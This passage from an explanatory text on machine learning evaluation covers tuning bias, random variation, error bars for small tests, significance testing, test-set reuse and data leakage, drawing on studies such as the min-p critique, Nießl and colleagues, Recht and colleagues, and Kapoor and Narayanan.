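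Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the data from the original min-p paper in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. Human participants had rated text from three samplers, but the original paper initially left out a third of the ratings, those for basic sampling, which removes no tokens. It also said that min-p "consistently" beat top-p in all settings, based on a single test that pooled the settings. In some of them top-p had a p of 0.1, which leaves very few tokens to choose from. Min-p's inventors later advised ignoring those settings and raised the value to 0.9 in a new experiment.

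In the remaining settings, the critics compared min-p with each rival on quality and variety at three temperatures, making 12 comparisons in all. Min-p was significantly better in five at the 5 per cent level, but in only one after correcting for the 12 tests. This contradicts the claim that min-p was "consistently" better. Min-p still had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, so the results don't show that the samplers are equally good. Because the same participants supplied all the ratings, the comparisons are not independent, and the data could reflect either a small advantage or none.

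In another experiment, a language model judged creative writing from each sampler against a fixed reference. Nguyen and colleagues had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for basic sampling. With the numbers from the invented example, taking the best of 20 settings for one method and the best of two for another would give the first an average false lead of 0.65 points.

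The min-p paper reported scores of 52.01 for min-p and 50.07 for top-p. The researchers had two scores for each sampler, and they reported the higher one for min-p and the lower one for top-p. Using the higher score for both would have reduced min-p's lead from 1.94 points to 1.58. According to an appendix, the main tables show the settings with the best overall results for each method, so the researchers may have chosen that top-p setting because it did better elsewhere.

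The critics then compared the samplers with equal tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They ran a large grid of settings, drew N of them at random for each sampler and recorded the best score. They repeated this 150 times for every N from 1 to 100 and averaged the results. Min-p had no general advantage at any N. The inventors pointed out that the critics had used a question format meant only for Llama models. With the standard format, min-p did better than the other samplers on two of 12 models.

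This is good evidence against the paper's claim that min-p performs better across benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about creative writing, because a mathematics problem has one right answer and variety earns no credit. The tests took about 6,000 hours of GPU time, which was too much for the critics to repeat them on a second benchmark.

### How far the design can move a ranking

Researchers who have no new method to promote face many of the same choices. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) measured how much such choices can matter. It started from a study led by Moritz Herrmann that had compared 13 ways of predicting how long cancer patients would survive, using 18 datasets. That study was neutral, meaning that its authors had no stake in which method won.

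They kept the predictions fixed and varied how they used them to rank the methods. They used either all 18 datasets or one of eight subsets, such as those with many patients. They then chose one of two metrics. One measures only how well a method orders patients by risk, while the other also measures how accurate its probabilities are. They had four ways to fill in scores for runs that had crashed and four ways to combine results across datasets. This gave 9 × 2 × 4 × 4, or 288, combinations, each of which a researcher might defend.

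Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one combination, and four others came second at best. The remaining method, a reference that ignores everything about the individual patient, came third at best. Ten of the 13 came last or joint last at least once.

A researcher could get a favourable result without searching all 288 combinations. Nießl and colleagues imagined one who starts from the original design, considers one choice at a time and keeps whichever option most helps a favoured method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and three more came within one place of it. For 11 of the 13, two changes or fewer were enough. The choice of metric and datasets had the largest influence.

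A change in rank can reflect a tiny difference in score, so the results do not mean that the methods are interchangeable. Some methods were also much more robust than others. One reference method, which uses only clinical information such as age, came first or second in about half of the combinations. But when a paper reports only one ranking, readers cannot tell whether the winner is robust.

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) asked whether comparisons in real papers favour the new method. For each of two tasks in biology, they took two papers that proposed new methods, reran both, and then tested each method under the other paper's design, with its datasets, rival methods and metrics. They stopped at four methods because few papers had code that could reproduce their results.

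All four methods did well under their inventors' designs, and three did worse under the other design. In its own paper, PINSPlus, which groups cancer patients into subtypes, produced groups that differed significantly in survival in 25 of 34 datasets, and its result was the strongest of any method in 21 of those. Under the design used for a rival method, NEMO, it was among the three worst methods on the corresponding measure. SFMEB, which looks for genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another, ranked first in 13 of the 15 simulated settings in its own paper, but did worse than all its competitors in 17 of the other paper's 24 settings.

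Of the four methods, only NEMO held up. Its inventors had tested it with a design from their earlier benchmark study, so they had fixed most of the choices before they had results for NEMO. One case proves little, but it is what one would expect if flexible designs were part of the problem.

The experiment also revealed an error that had worked against the inventors. A default option in the software used for SFMEB's paper had sometimes subtracted a rival's bad score from 1, turning it into a good one. With correct scores, SFMEB beat its rivals by more than its inventors had claimed, so they evidently had not looked for every possible advantage.

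### When an outsider gets a weak result

When a method fails for someone else, its inventor can often plausibly reply that the outsider did not know how to run it. Nießl and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation of their own results, because they kept each method's original settings or defaults when they moved it to new data, and its inventors might have chosen better ones. Critics can also make mistakes. The proposal for a refutations track cites a group that attacked a method for making networks harder to fool, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims.

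Careful comparisons can also disagree. In the same year, Semenov and colleagues found that an optimiser called Mars beat another called Muon, and Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to the amount of text in each training step, which was at least four times larger in their experiments than in the ones Semenov's group had tuned most thoroughly. Mars averages out noise, which helps most when each step contains little text. Wen and colleagues had also tuned Muon's learning rate separately for different parts of the network.

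An outsider can test the inventor's reply by trying to match the published score on the original benchmark. Melis and colleagues' highway network beat its inventors' score even with fewer than half as many weights, so poor tuning cannot explain why it lost to the LSTM. In the recommender studies, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used the inventors' own code and data and, in all but a case or two, their reported settings, so the main change was adding well-tuned older methods. If a new method keeps its published score and a tuned baseline beats it, the original baseline was too weak.

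When outsiders test a method on new data, they have no published score to match. They can instead plot each method's best score against the number of settings tried, as the critics of min-p did. If the new method starts behind the baseline and overtakes it after 50 settings, an outsider who tried only five has underrated it. The plot would also show how much tuning the method needs, which matters to users who, like the outsiders, are not experts in it.

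A method may also fail because the new data are outside the range of problems it was meant for. Nießl and colleagues, for example, left out patients with missing measurements because PINSPlus cannot handle them. NEMO can, so the exclusion removed one of its main advantages. Inventors could prevent some disputes by stating in advance which problems their method should work on.

To narrow down why PINSPlus had performed poorly, Nießl and colleagues swapped the datasets, competitors and metrics separately. On the survival measures, PINSPlus always ranked first on its inventors' datasets and always among the worst on NEMO's, so the data explained the difference. NEMO's ten datasets covered cancers that were also among the original 34, and PINSPlus had found significant differences in nine of those ten, but the two teams had prepared the measurements differently.

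This still fits both explanations. The inventors of PINSPlus may have developed a method that works only with their own way of preparing data, or they may have known how to adapt it to NEMO's. Nießl and colleagues suggest involving a method's inventors in later comparisons. If the PINSPlus team chose the method's settings for NEMO's datasets without seeing the results and it performed well again, the outsiders had probably run it badly. If it still performed poorly, the original result probably depended on how the team had prepared its own data.

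## Random variation and the missing population of datasets

Even if two groups tune their methods equally well and agree on the data, chance can lead them to different results. Applied statisticians treat a reported score as one draw from the distribution of scores that the same method could have received with a different seed, data split or set of test photographs. The invented paper's scores of 79.4 and 78.2 per cent are two such draws.

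### Sources of variation

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much such scores vary on five tasks, including classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, judging the tone of English sentences and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of chance in training, they trained a network 200 times, varying only that source.

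The choice of data caused the most variance (the square of the standard deviation). They measured this by repeatedly drawing a new training set at random from the available examples and testing the network on the rest. The random initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order in which the network saw the training examples. They also ran automatic searches for good hyperparameters, repeating each kind of search 20 times with up to 200 trials. The searches ended with different settings, which on average caused about as much variance as the initial weights.

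Much of the variation from the data came from the limited size of the test set. On the classification tasks, scores varied roughly as much as one would expect from the number of test examples alone. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement of one record-setting paper over the previous one.

Researchers who repeat an experiment often change only the seed for the initial weights. Their runs then share a data split and a set of hyperparameters, so if the split happens to favour the new method, it does so in every run. If V is the variance of one run's score and ρ is the correlation between runs, the average of k runs has a variance of

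V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k.

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. If ρ is 0.5, the average of 100 runs has a variance of 0.505V, no better than the average of two independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar result. On the task where it helped most, retraining up to 100 times with new initial weights reduced the variance about as much as two complete repetitions of the experiment. Also varying the data split and the other random choices reduced it as much as between two and 100 repetitions, depending on the task. A hundred such runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours when they also repeated the tuning each time.

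*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) derives the same limit for retraining on one fixed split. Averaging reduces the variance by at most a factor of 1/ρ, no matter how many runs researchers use.

### Five seeds against five seeds

In reinforcement learning, the seed alone can change a result substantially. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used the TRPO algorithm to train a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, to run. They repeated the training ten times, changing only the seed, then divided the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average reward during training. The two curves were so far apart that a reader would have thought they came from different algorithms.

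A t-test divides the difference between the averages of two groups by its standard error, the standard deviation expected of that difference by chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups came from the same distribution. When results were averaged over the course of training, the test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, although both groups came from the same distribution.

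Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and even with a sound test, about six of these would show a difference significant at the 5 per cent level. The experiment therefore shows that an average of five seeds can mislead, but it does not measure how often this happens. Some papers of the time reported an average of fewer than five runs, or only the best of several.

Large gaps between algorithms can also be inconclusive with so few runs. On another simulated robot, ACKTR earned 44 per cent more reward than DDPG, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that advantage ran from −81 to +112 per cent.

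More seeds would have narrowed the interval but would not have removed differences between implementations. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network size and got average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher could measure any one of these averages precisely and still be wrong about TRPO in general.

### Standard errors for 30 questions and ten splits

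A company's language model has already finished training by the time an outsider tests it. The remaining chance is in the choice of test questions and in any randomness in the answers. If a model has a probability p of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, its score on n independent questions has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p)/n ).

On a test of 30 questions with p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a score of 50 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy from 32 to 68 per cent. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,500 questions.

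If two models with accuracies near 50 per cent answer separate sets of 30 questions, the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times that of a single model's score, or 12.9 points, and only a gap of more than 25 points is significant. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so part of the chance variation cancels out. If the two models' scores across questions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap falls to 9.1 points and a gap of 18 points is significant.

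Miller also separates the variance due to the choice of questions from that due to randomness in the model's answers. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. The choice of questions then accounts for a third of the variance and the randomness of the answers for two-thirds. Asking each question ten times reduces the standard error on the 30-question test from 9.1 points to 5.8. Asking each a million times reduces it only to 5.3, because there are still only 30 questions.

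Researchers who train their own models have a similar problem when they repeatedly split one dataset at random. Suppose the invented paper compares the two methods on ten such splits, each using 90 per cent of the photographs for training and the rest for testing. The average gain is 1.2 points, and the standard deviation of the ten gains, s, is 1.5 points. The usual formula for the standard error is s√(1/J), where J is the number of splits. This gives 0.47 points, so t is 2.5, above the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level.

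But the ten gains are not independent, since any two training sets share about 90 per cent of their photographs. Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio worked out a correction. As *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) explains, they argued that the results of two splits have a correlation roughly equal to the test set's share of the data, here 0.1. This affects the calculation twice. The average of correlated results varies more than that of independent ones, and the observed s is too small because it misses the variation that all the splits have in common. Combining the two effects replaces 1/J with

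1/J + n_test/n_train,

where n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training examples. For ten 90/10 splits, this is 1/10 + 1/9, or 0.211, instead of 0.1. The standard error becomes √2.11, or 1.45, times as large. In the example it rises to 0.69 points, t falls to 1.7, and the gain is no longer significant.

The correction matters more when there are more splits, because 1/J shrinks while 1/9 stays the same. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 splits in which the correction raises the p-value from 0.00006 to 0.09. The assumed correlation is only an approximation. An earlier test by Thomas Dietterich limits the overlap instead, by dividing the data in half five times and using each half once for training and once for testing. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) compares both tests with other procedures.

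### Small leads on reasoning tests

Thirty questions is a realistic number. AIME'24, the competition problems on which rounding errors changed scores so much, has 30, and the similar AMC'23 has 40. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small models on both, using 20 seeds for the random choice of tokens. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation on 30 independently answered questions cannot exceed 9.1 points. In their main results, most models with 1.5 billion weights had standard deviations between 3 and 8 points on AIME'24.

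Changing the temperature used to generate text also moved some scores by up to 15 points, and changing the top-p setting moved them by up to 8. Across five computing clusters with different hardware, one model's average score varied by up to 8 points and another's by up to 6. Some of the variation between clusters may be due to chance, because an average over ten seeds has a standard error of about two points, so five such averages would typically span four or five points.

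Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under uniform conditions, with ten seeds for the small tests. Many of these models were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B that their developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. OpenRS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent on several tests. In the retest, the original model scored 28.7 per cent on AIME'24, and the three OpenRS versions scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 per cent. None of these improvements was significant.

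| Average score (per cent) | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

STILL-3, another of these models, had a lead of 6.0 points on AIME'24. That is about 2.6 standard errors if the seeds are the only source of uncertainty, which would normally count as significant. On the 30 new problems of AIME'25, its lead was 1.7 points, less than one standard error. Averaging over ten seeds gave a fairly precise estimate of how the model did on the first 30 problems, but this was a poor guide to the next 30. Its developers may also have tuned it to the older test. DeepScaleR's lead was about the same on both tests, and Hochlehnert and colleagues considered it the only model in this group with robust improvements.

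Larger effects remained in the retest. On the larger MATH500 test, reinforcement learning raised the score from 64 to 79 per cent for a seven-billion-weight model not yet trained to follow instructions. Training on written-out solutions from stronger models, as with OpenThinker, raised scores on both years' AIME problems by about 18 points.

### Error bars for small tests

Miller's standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue that many tests of language models are too small for this approximation. They simulated tests of models with known accuracies. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the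 time, and with fewer questions they were less reliable.

They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval, from 1927, contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from that accuracy rather than from the observed score. The Bayesian interval treats all accuracies as equally likely before the test, then updates those probabilities with the results. The table compares the usual interval with Wilson's for a test of 30 questions.

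| Correct answers | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 | 32 to 68% | 33 to 67% |
| 29 of 30 | 90 to 103% | 83 to 99% |
| 30 of 30 | 100 to 100% | 89 to 100% |

The choice of formula matters most for tests that the best models have almost solved. When a model gets nearly all the questions right, the usual formula gives either a range that extends above 100% accuracy or no uncertainty at all. The choice hardly matters for a model that gets half of them right.

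The simulations gave the Bayesian method an advantage, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they tried other distributions, the method still generally did at least as well as the usual intervals. They agree with Miller that researchers should report error bars, and they accept using the central limit theorem for tests with thousands of independent questions.

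Dependence between questions is often the more serious problem. Several questions may be about the same passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage gets them all wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this. On the reading test DROP, these were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. But Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction also fails on small tests.

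In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points on 100 problems made up of ten variants of each of ten templates. With the ten templates, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the model's score on the whole collection only 51 per cent of the time.

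A standard formula from survey research explains most of this. If each source supplies m problems and results on problems from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as with independent problems. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so ten variants of each multiply the variance by 7.7, and the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

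One remedy is to resample whole templates from the test, which shows how much the score depends on the choice of templates. This raised the intervals' success rate to 85 per cent. Qiu did better by estimating ρ from other questions beforehand. Resampling was also tried on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. When all 40 tasks in a test came from one project, none of the resampling intervals contained the score on the full set, because a single project gives no information about how much projects differ.

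### The undefined population of datasets

In most papers, researchers aim to show that a method will also do well on datasets they did not try. For this purpose, a whole dataset counts as one observation, however many photographs or questions it contains. In 2006 Janez Demšar recommended ways of testing such comparisons, including the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two methods. The test ranks the datasets by the size of the gap between the methods, then checks whether the ranks of one method's wins add up to more than chance would explain.

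If two methods were equally good, each of the 1,024 (2^10) possible patterns of wins and losses on ten benchmarks would be equally likely. One method wins all ten in only two of these patterns, so when a new method wins on all ten benchmarks in a paper, the p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

To extend this result to other datasets, researchers must assume that the ten are a random sample from some population. A pollster can define the population as a country's voters and draw names from a register, but nobody has defined the population of datasets, and it is hard to see how anyone would. It might include all photograph collections or only those of everyday objects, and a hospital archive with a million X-rays might count once or a million times. The choice of definition could change which method is better on average.

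Herrmann and colleagues consider this a basic obstacle to confirming anything about methods in general. They quote the statistician David Hand, who wrote in 2006 that the datasets in a comparison "will not be representative of real data sets in any formal sense". In 1998, Dietterich had already called the proper use of real datasets in such experiments "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning". Herrmann and colleagues think researchers still do not know how to generalise from one collection of datasets to another.

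Researchers often choose benchmarks because they are public, easy to use and familiar to reviewers. Ten wins make it hard to believe that the methods are equally good on datasets of that sort, but they don't show whether the new method will win on a hospital's records. PINSPlus, for example, did well on its inventors' 34 datasets but poorly on another team's. The p-value can mislead even about similar datasets. If five of the ten benchmarks were made from photographs on one website and the other five from photographs on another, the paper has something closer to two observations than ten.

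The problem is smaller for other sources of chance. Researchers can draw as many random seeds as they want, so the population of seeds is well defined. Test photographs may be a random sample from one large collection, which makes the conclusion valid at least for that collection. Statisticians can therefore calculate the uncertainty from the seed much more reliably than the uncertainty about new datasets, although users of a method usually care more about new datasets.

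Researchers can avoid the difficulty by limiting their conclusions to the datasets they tested. Bouthillier and colleagues describe a proposal by Dror and colleagues to test the improvement on each dataset separately, correct for the number of tests, and accept a method only if it improves on every dataset. Readers then have to judge whether their own data are similar.

### How significance testing became a ritual

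The usual form of significance test combines two theories that give tests different purposes. The statistician Ronald Fisher started with a single null hypothesis, for example that two methods are equally good, and used the p-value to measure the evidence against it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule for deciding between two hypotheses. Their approach required researchers to state in advance how large an effect they cared about and how often they would tolerate a false alarm or a missed effect, then collect enough data to keep both errors that rare. In this theory, all that matters about the p-value is which side of the threshold it falls on.

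In the common mixture, researchers test a null hypothesis of no difference and announce a discovery if p is below 0.05. They specify no alternative hypothesis and do not calculate how much data they need, yet they read a very small p-value as a sign of a strong or important result. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls such habits statistical rituals, and Herrmann and colleagues blame them for replication crises outside machine learning. Herrmann and colleagues credit a 2006 paper by Drummond with an earlier and more detailed warning to machine learning researchers.

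Routine testing can produce a crisis even if every test is correct. Suppose that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that researchers try 1,000 methods, of which 100 really add 0.5 points and 900 add nothing. Every team runs its method and the baseline with five seeds each. The standard error of the gain is 0.5 × √(2/5), or 0.32 points, so a gain must exceed 0.62 points to be significant. A method that really adds 0.5 points passes this test only 35 per cent of the time, and one that adds nothing passes 2.5 per cent of the time.

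If journals publish only the significant gains, readers will see about 57 methods, of which about 35 work and 22 don't. The 35 will look better than they are, with an average reported gain of 0.83 points instead of 0.5, because the threshold excludes smaller measurements. When other teams repeat the 57 experiments with five new seeds, they will find a significant gain in only about 13.

Following Neyman and Pearson would have prevented much of this. Before starting, the teams would have calculated that they needed 16 seeds per method to detect a gain of 0.5 points four times out of five. But selective publication of significant results matters just as much in this example, and it does not depend on anyone misunderstanding a p-value, so it may be a mistake to blame the crises mainly on the ritual.

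Researchers can also increase false discoveries by choosing the data or the analysis after seeing which gives a significant result. Gundersen and colleagues list this practice, known as p-hacking, and also list presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as if it had come first. Either practice makes the 5 per cent false-alarm rate meaningless, as would trying 20 variants and testing only the best.

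Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, want more hypothesis testing in machine learning, though they recognise that fields with strong incentives to report p-values below 0.05 have had reproducibility crises. They cite a review of 127 studies in biomedicine and psychology that journals had agreed to publish before the results were known; 61 per cent reported negative results. They also recommend treating the choice of dataset, optimiser and hyperparameters as physicists treat uncertain features of an experiment, so that each choice widens the error bars. They suspect that, with these wider error bars, the improvements claimed in a significant share of record-setting papers would have been undetectable.

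Henderson and colleagues also ask for significance tests. Herrmann and colleagues warn against the demand for routine testing and cite them as an example, but the two groups disagree less than this suggests. Henderson and colleagues also want confidence intervals and calculations of how many runs an experiment needs, and they doubt that the standard corrected tests suit reinforcement learning. Herrmann and colleagues say they do not oppose testing in general. They refer to Demšar's tests as one way to compare methods across datasets, provided researchers prepare as carefully as in other empirical fields and calculate the sample size first.

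Many papers use too few datasets for Demšar's test to produce a significant result. According to Bouthillier and colleagues, machine learning papers typically use only three to five. With five datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so even a method that wins on every dataset cannot reach the 5 per cent level.

For comparisons on a single dataset, Bouthillier and colleagues propose a rule closer to Neyman and Pearson's theory. Researchers estimate the probability that the new method would beat the old one in a single pair of runs. They accept the new method only if that probability is clearly above 50 per cent and the results are compatible with a probability of at least 75 per cent. In simulations based on their five tasks, with 50 runs per method, the rule had a false alarm rate of about 5 per cent and missed about 30 per cent of real improvements. Comparing one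 run of each method gave a false alarm rate of about 10 per cent and missed about 75 per cent of real improvements. The 75 per cent threshold is a convention that suited their five tasks, and other researchers might reasonably choose a higher or lower one.

Neither Demšar's test nor this rule can correct a comparison in which the authors tuned only their own method. Herrmann and colleagues therefore object to review forms that simply ask whether the authors ran statistical tests.

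## Reused test sets, leakage and contamination

Error bars and significance tests assume that the test data played no part in choosing the model. Theorists rely on this assumption to prove how close a test score is to a model's true accuracy. Statisticians turn it into a rule, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Engineers instead put their test sets "on the internet for everyone to use freely", as Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

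More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, which has only 10,000 test photographs, and most of the researchers probably tried several models. Some researchers also tune their models directly on the data they use to report results. The organisers of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, withheld the official test labels, so researchers report scores on its validation set, which was meant for choosing settings. Many also use it to choose settings. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) point out in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that the official example program for PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, checks a network on the ImageNet validation set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version.

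### From 1.4 points to no guarantee

The bound from the mango example also applies to test sets if researchers fix all their models before testing them on the same cases. The number of models, k, replaces the number of rules. With 10,000 test cases and 95 per cent confidence, the largest error is at most 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. The bound grows slowly because k appears only inside a logarithm.

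The bound no longer applies if researchers see earlier models' scores before designing the next one. The error can then be of order √(k/n), as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) explain in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. With k = 1,000 models and n = 10,000 test cases, √(k/n) is about 0.32, or 32 percentage points, although the error also depends on a constant.

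A contestant can produce an error of this kind without looking at any photographs. Suppose each of 10,000 test photographs shows either a cat or a dog, and she submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Each set scores close to 50 per cent, typically half a percentage point above or below. She reverses all the answers in every set that scored below 50 per cent, so the 1,000 sets now beat chance by an average of 0.4 percentage points. She then takes the majority answer for each photograph. The small advantages add up, and the majority answers are right for about 60 per cent of the test photographs, although the same method would get 50 per cent on new ones.

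The scores of her original 1,000 sets are very likely all within 2.3 points of their true accuracy, as the bound implies. The final vote's score is off by ten points because she constructed the vote from the earlier scores. Researchers do something similar, with better intentions, when they combine the models that did best on a test set. Even if each of the 15,000 papers on CIFAR-10 had tested just one model, √(k/n) would exceed 1, and the theory would give no guarantee about the latest scores.

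### New photographs for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether this had happened by building new test sets of 2,000 photographs for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took photographs from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they used only photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They then used the new sets to test models from about ten years of research.

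Every model was less accurate on the new photographs, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent and stayed in first place. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent and came third, almost as accurate as the new leader.

Chance cannot explain such large drops, because the exact 95 per cent interval for accuracy on 10,000 photographs extends at most one point either way. The remaining explanations are that years of reuse fitted the models to the old test photographs, or that the new photographs are harder.

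The later models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets. If reuse were to blame, they would be expected to lose the most, because they had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test sets. Each point of improvement on the old test sets went with an improvement of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 photographs and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. This is good evidence that the improvements were real, but it doesn't rule out all overfitting, partly because a harder test can widen the gap between better and worse models. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

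They had direct evidence that the choice of photographs matters. For ImageNet, they showed online workers grids of candidate photographs and asked them to select those containing a particular object, such as a bow. They then built three test sets from the same candidates, all correctly labelled. On the photographs that workers selected most often, the models scored an average of 2 points higher than on the original test set. They scored 3 points lower on photographs that at least 70 per cent of workers had selected, and 12 points lower on a set whose selection rates matched the original's. The ways of selecting photographs therefore changed the average score by up to 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst networks of the previous several years.

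Data from Kaggle, which runs machine learning competitions, avoid this difficulty. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants can see their public scores throughout the competition but their private scores only at the end, so any systematic difference between the two should come from adapting to the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

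"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" found little overfitting in Kaggle competitions, even in one with 35,000 submissions. In 29 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private test accuracy differed by an average of roughly two points or less, in either direction. The other five had obvious problems. One had not split its data at random, three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 cases, and the fifth had about 4,000 test cases, but these were brain recordings from only seven people.

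Public scores for the top tenth of submissions were sometimes too high, by about one point in one of the four largest competitions. Differences between public and private scores were also larger than would be likely by chance alone, especially for the best submissions. So some adaptation probably occurred, but it was too small to affect the results much. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test cases as a reasonable safeguard. All 120 competitions involved classification, so the finding may not apply to contests where models predict a quantity such as a price.

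### Why the rankings survived

Hardt concludes from such studies that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because they often carry over to new data while the scores do not. The most striking support comes from *ImageNot*, in which Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately as different from it as possible, using noisy material from the web. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

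This is encouraging for external validity, but the designs came from many years of research and often differed by several points. A new method that leads by 1.2 points is more like the top ImageNet models, whose ranking changed on the new photographs. Nießl and colleagues compared 13 ways of predicting cancer survival, and that ranking also changed easily with the choice of datasets or metric. Hardt's claim is therefore much safer for large differences between models than for the small gains that many papers report.

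One proposed explanation for why reuse did so little damage is that models resemble each other. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) examined 66 ImageNet models and found that any two were both right or both wrong on an average of 85 per cent of the photographs, compared with 62 per cent if their mistakes had been independent. Unusually easy photographs in a test set therefore raise all the models' scores together, so testing a thousand similar models gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a misleading score.

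Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 photographs and still have 95 per cent confidence that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. For models with typical accuracy, the number was 257,397 without accounting for similarity between the models, and about four times as many after accounting for it. Both figures apply to models fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues also proved that similarity can reduce the error when researchers choose models after seeing earlier scores, but gave no comparable number for that case.

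Another explanation is the number of categories. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one in the cat-and-dog example, but rules out only one of 1,000 categories in ImageNet. Feldman and colleagues proved that if an attacker knows nothing about the answers beforehand, the number of scores needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. They then attacked ImageNet, using a good model's predictions to narrow down the options, and their best attack gained only about 3 points from 5,000 scores. Researchers trying to build a better model are unlikely to overfit as much by accident.

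Researchers may also ignore most of the scores they see. Avrim Blum and Hardt proposed that competitions report a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, and pointed out that researchers already follow a similar rule informally when they build on the current record and forget the failures. The contestant with the random answers needed all 1,000 scores. If she had been told only the new records, she would have seen seven or eight scores on average, too few for her method to work.

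Mania and colleagues think the full explanation probably combines several of these. All of these explanations concern people who learn about the test set only through scores. A model can learn much more about the test set if the test data, or something closely related to them, are used in its training.

### Eight ways to leak the answer

Data leakage happens when a model receives information in training that it would not have in real use. It has been especially common where scientists in fields outside machine learning use models to make predictions and draw conclusions from the accuracy of those predictions. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023).

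| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | scoring a model on its own training data |
| Joint preparation of the data | filling in missing training values with the help of test cases |
| Choosing inputs on all the data | picking the genes that best match the diagnosis in all patients |
| Duplicates | the same record in both the training and test sets |
| An illegitimate input | predicting high blood pressure from the use of blood pressure drugs |
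| Information from the future | training on later years and testing on earlier ones |
| Related cases | tissue images from one patient in both sets |
| An unrepresentative test set | leaving out borderline cases of autism |

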